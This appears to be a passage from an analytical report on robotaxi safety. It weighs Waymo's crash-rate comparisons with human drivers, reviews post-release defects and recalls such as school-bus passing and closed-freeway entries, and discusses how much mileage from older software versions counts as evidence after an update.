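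Waymo's three crashes with a serious injury or worse include any fatal ones, so these totals alone don't settle the question. The count could also rise, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category until it obtains the police report. Waymo's caution is reasonable because, even if its cars have 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, a test over this distance would have only about a 66% chance of showing any reduction.

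### Is the comparison with human drivers fair?

Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers because, by the estimate it uses, police never hear about 32% of crashes with injuries. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries.

Companies must report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, so Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They excluded about a quarter of the incidents for other reasons, such as a human driving at the time, and judged only 22% of the rest to be possibly reportable. These judgments are subjective, but police were involved in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable and 16% of those they did not.

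The choice of area makes a bigger difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including suburbs. Waymo's weighting seems fairer for a taxi service that works mainly in dense districts. Waymo has fewer injury crashes than the benchmark by both methods, 90% fewer by its own figures and 76% fewer by the IIHS figures. But the benchmarks differ fivefold, which is a good reason not to take any single percentage too literally.

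Neither comparison adjusts for the time of day, because there are no suitable figures on how far people drive at each hour. Quartz (2026) reported another objection from analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. This limits where the result applies but doesn't count against the result itself, because a company has to show that its system is safe within its ODD, and Waymo's excludes unmapped roads.

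Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty, which reduces the number of people a crash can injure. Of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS sample of reportable crashes, 31 had no occupants. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 28% of crashes involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human-driven cars. The share was 44% for driverless cars with someone inside, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployment have fallen by as much as crashes with injuries, which is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain the whole result.

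Critics also object to the comparison with an average driver. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human standard "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues say beating it does not by itself make a system safe. Waymo answers that comparing with the average shows the effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs.

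Newer car equipment also explains little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for all human drivers and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance.

Waymo employees wrote many of the studies, and Waymo worked on the insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Several have passed peer review, and outsiders can download the crash data and recalculate the results. The IIHS study is independent, but it relies on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions written by the companies.

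Those descriptions can mislead a reader. Jang used a language model to extract facts from them and compared the results with separate data on where the vehicles touched. The contact data showed that the automated car hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's answers matched in only 7 of those. Jang attributes this to the way operators frame their accounts. Serious crashes leave less room for framing because facts such as an airbag deployment are hard to obscure.

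Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. The uncertainty interval just includes no difference, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. But there is no sign of the increase that some had expected if robotaxis braked for no visible reason.

### Other fleets

Teoh and colleagues found that companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage, and no national rule requires them to. They could therefore count crashes for other fleets but not calculate rates, so the counts don't show which of those fleets was safer. From July 2021 to December 2024, Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had 50 possibly reportable crashes, 41 of them in driverless operation. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 10, including those with a human supervisor.

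The IIHS study gives no separate figure for Tesla, which launched its robotaxi service in 2025, after the study period. Baidu runs its main service in China, which the American crash reports do not cover. The IIHS result is therefore not evidence for or against either fleet.

Jang compared the mix of crashes instead of their rate because the mileage was missing. Single-vehicle crashes, and crashes where one car turns across another's path, make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The method can include every company that reports to NHTSA, but a fleet could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash far too often. Waymo also accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes in the comparison, so the result is weak evidence about other companies.

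### Problems that appeared only after release

Companies have discovered several functional insufficiencies only with driverless cars already on public roads:

| Hazardous behaviour | Triggering condition | Response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian | She was under the car after a collision | Software recall | Cruise never resumed driverless service |
| Waymo cars passed stopped school buses | A stopped bus that the waiting car seemed to be blocking | Software update | More cars passed school buses |
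| Waymo cars could drive into floodwater | A flooded lane on a faster road | Limits in bad weather and updated maps | The recall notice listed the final fix as still in development |
| Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes | Closed ramps and construction zones | Restrictions on freeway driving | More cars entered closed lanes |
| A Waymo car crashed while following an officer's directions | Something briefly hid the officer | Software update | Too recent to judge |

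In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres. Pulling over is normally a sensible response to a collision, but the software had not recognised where she was. The problem was discovered through her injury. Cruise recalled its cars the next month to change how they respond after a collision. It had already stopped driverless operation, so there is no record of how the repaired software performed without a driver.

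The *school-bus problem* is the most informative case because a software update caused it. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo explained the defect in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. Using these predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, so the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

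Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in such events and found the cause. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency opened its own investigation that month after a media report about one incident. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought there had probably been other cases. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

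Waymo's cars kept passing school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the same bus. The Waymo car's failure had a different cause from the one in the recall, because it resulted from the remote assistant's wrong answer. ISO 21448 covers remote assistance too, so Waymo's safety case has to include that mistake.

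In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the 2025 fix had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin schools had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta schools six. In one violation, a car stopped briefly and moved off while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and the police do not see every violation.

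The freeway problem also came back. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs. NHTSA says that in the June 2026 recall, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a permanent fix. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three times on 9 November. California then called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from its freeways. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars, again without a final fix. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

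In the flood recall, a car on a faster road could detect a flooded lane that might be too deep to cross, and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Perception wasn't the main problem, so in SOTIF terms this looks more like an insufficiency of specification than a performance insufficiency. The recall over the officer's signals came after a collision. The car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but then something blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

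NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a crash on 23 January 2026 in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries. It is too early to say whether a functional insufficiency contributed.

After the IIHS study, the head of the association of state highway safety offices told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video. That is the right way to judge total harm, but a crash rate would not have revealed the known school-bus and closed-lane incidents, because they caused no collisions. These incidents show that the cars can repeatedly do something dangerous, and a regulator who waited for crash statistics would not act until someone was hurt.

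### What the standard asks for after release

Clause 13 of ISO 21448, on the operation phase, covers topics for observation and a process for evaluating and resolving issues. A company therefore has to decide in advance what to look for, assess what it finds, and act on it.

The first school-bus recall followed this pattern. Waymo observed an incident, found the cause, compared the risk with that from human drivers, and changed the software. Eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the last car's update, and the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in that time. That is fast compared with a recall that sends owners to a garage, but it protected children less well than the speed suggests, because cars with the defect stayed on the road while engineers worked on it.

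Crashes are easy to detect because sensors register the impact. Driving mistakes that don't cause a crash are harder to detect, because software that misjudged the situation will not report an error. School buses in Austin carry cameras that record passing vehicles, which gave the schools their own evidence, but few other triggering conditions are recorded independently.

### How much does old mileage count after an update?

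Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven by many versions of its software. Retraining a network produces a different network, and the school-bus case shows how changing one component can make an old, apparently harmless feature hazardous.

Waymo gives two reasons for pooling miles from different software versions. Splitting the miles by version would leave too few for clear results, and researchers routinely pool different systems, such as emergency brakes from several carmakers, to measure what a technology achieves. Both are good reasons when measuring whether Waymo's service has reduced crashes. But the pooled results don't show that a newly installed version is safe, and Waymo relies on its release process for that.

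Waymo's fleet is now large enough for some safety checks on individual software versions. It drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. If Waymo replaced its software every six weeks, each version would drive about 23 million miles and have about 15 injury crashes at the average rate so far. If an update doubled that rate, a simple statistical test at the end of the six weeks would detect the increase about nine times in ten. Serious-injury crashes are too rare for this test. Even at double their rate so far, a version would have a 60% chance of finishing its six weeks without one.

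To assess rare harm, the company has to count at least some of the miles driven by earlier versions. Suppose it counts each of those miles as a fraction *w* of a new one. At the human rate of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, it needs 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars do better. If there were no fatal crashes in its 23 million new miles and 248 million old ones, *w* must still be at least 0.46. There is no agreed way to measure *w*. It should be close to 1 after a small change to the route planner, and much lower after the company replaces the whole perception network.

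Developers use several arguments to justify a high value. One comes from *regression tests*, in which they run the old and new software on the same recorded or simulated situations. Suppose the old version fails in 20 of 100,000 encounters and the new one in 15. If only 5 failures are common to both, the new version fails in 10 encounters that the old one handled. Engineers should examine those 10 before release.

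Regression tests catch only the errors they measure. A car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone would pass a test that checks only for collisions. To catch the 2025 defect, Waymo would have needed a test with a long enough wait at a school bus and a rule that the car must stay stopped until the stop arm goes in. Waymo doesn't explain in its recall report why its pre-release tests missed the problem.

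A *staged release* limits the harm from errors that the tests miss. The company installs the new version on a few cars, watches them, and then adds more. Waymo distributed the school-bus fix this way over 12 days. But the faulty version had also taken several weeks to go from first release to broad deployment, and the first known incident came after that. The 12 citations amount to about one per 1.2 million miles, so a short first stage would probably have produced none.

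Developers can also argue that the rest of the system still protects people when one part gets worse. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing school buses. The lack of collisions supports this claim, but 12 citations are a small sample.

The most persuasive argument is that if a company has approved dozens of versions through the same release process, and their combined record is very good, the process probably works. Waymo uses its crash data this way, to check its safety case after the fact. The 68% reduction that Teoh and colleagues found offers some support. It is close to the 64% and 55% that earlier studies found for Waymo and its predecessor at Google, so the improvement over human drivers has lasted through years of new software and new cities.

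This argument is weaker when the company changes where its cars drive. Waymo's crash comparison covers surface streets only. On freeways, the cars encountered construction zones they couldn't handle, although the process that approved them had an excellent record in cities. Teoh and colleagues likewise warn that their result may not apply to places where Waymo does not yet operate.

### A good record is not available before the first release

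Waymo's record shows whether its fleet *has been* safe. A company launching its first driverless car has no such record and must show beforehand that the car will be safe enough. In 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, its cars drove 74,000 miles there without a driver. At Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Phoenix, about 0.007 crashes with a serious injury would be expected over that distance, so even a crash-free year would have been almost no evidence about the risk of serious harm.

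Before a first release, a company has to rely on supervised driving, track tests, simulation and analysis of the design. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its simulated car. The car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about familiar kinds of crash, such as those caused by speeding, but it cannot reveal kinds of error that no human driver in Chandler had made.

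Waymo's success makes its early evidence look better in hindsight. It shows that a company can get from simulation and supervised testing to a fleet with far fewer injuries than human drivers cause, but not that another company with similar-looking test results will do the same. Uber and Cruise also put automated cars on public roads, and each closed its programme after one of its cars hit a pedestrian. A regulator assessing a new applicant's safety case has to consider those companies as well as Waymo.
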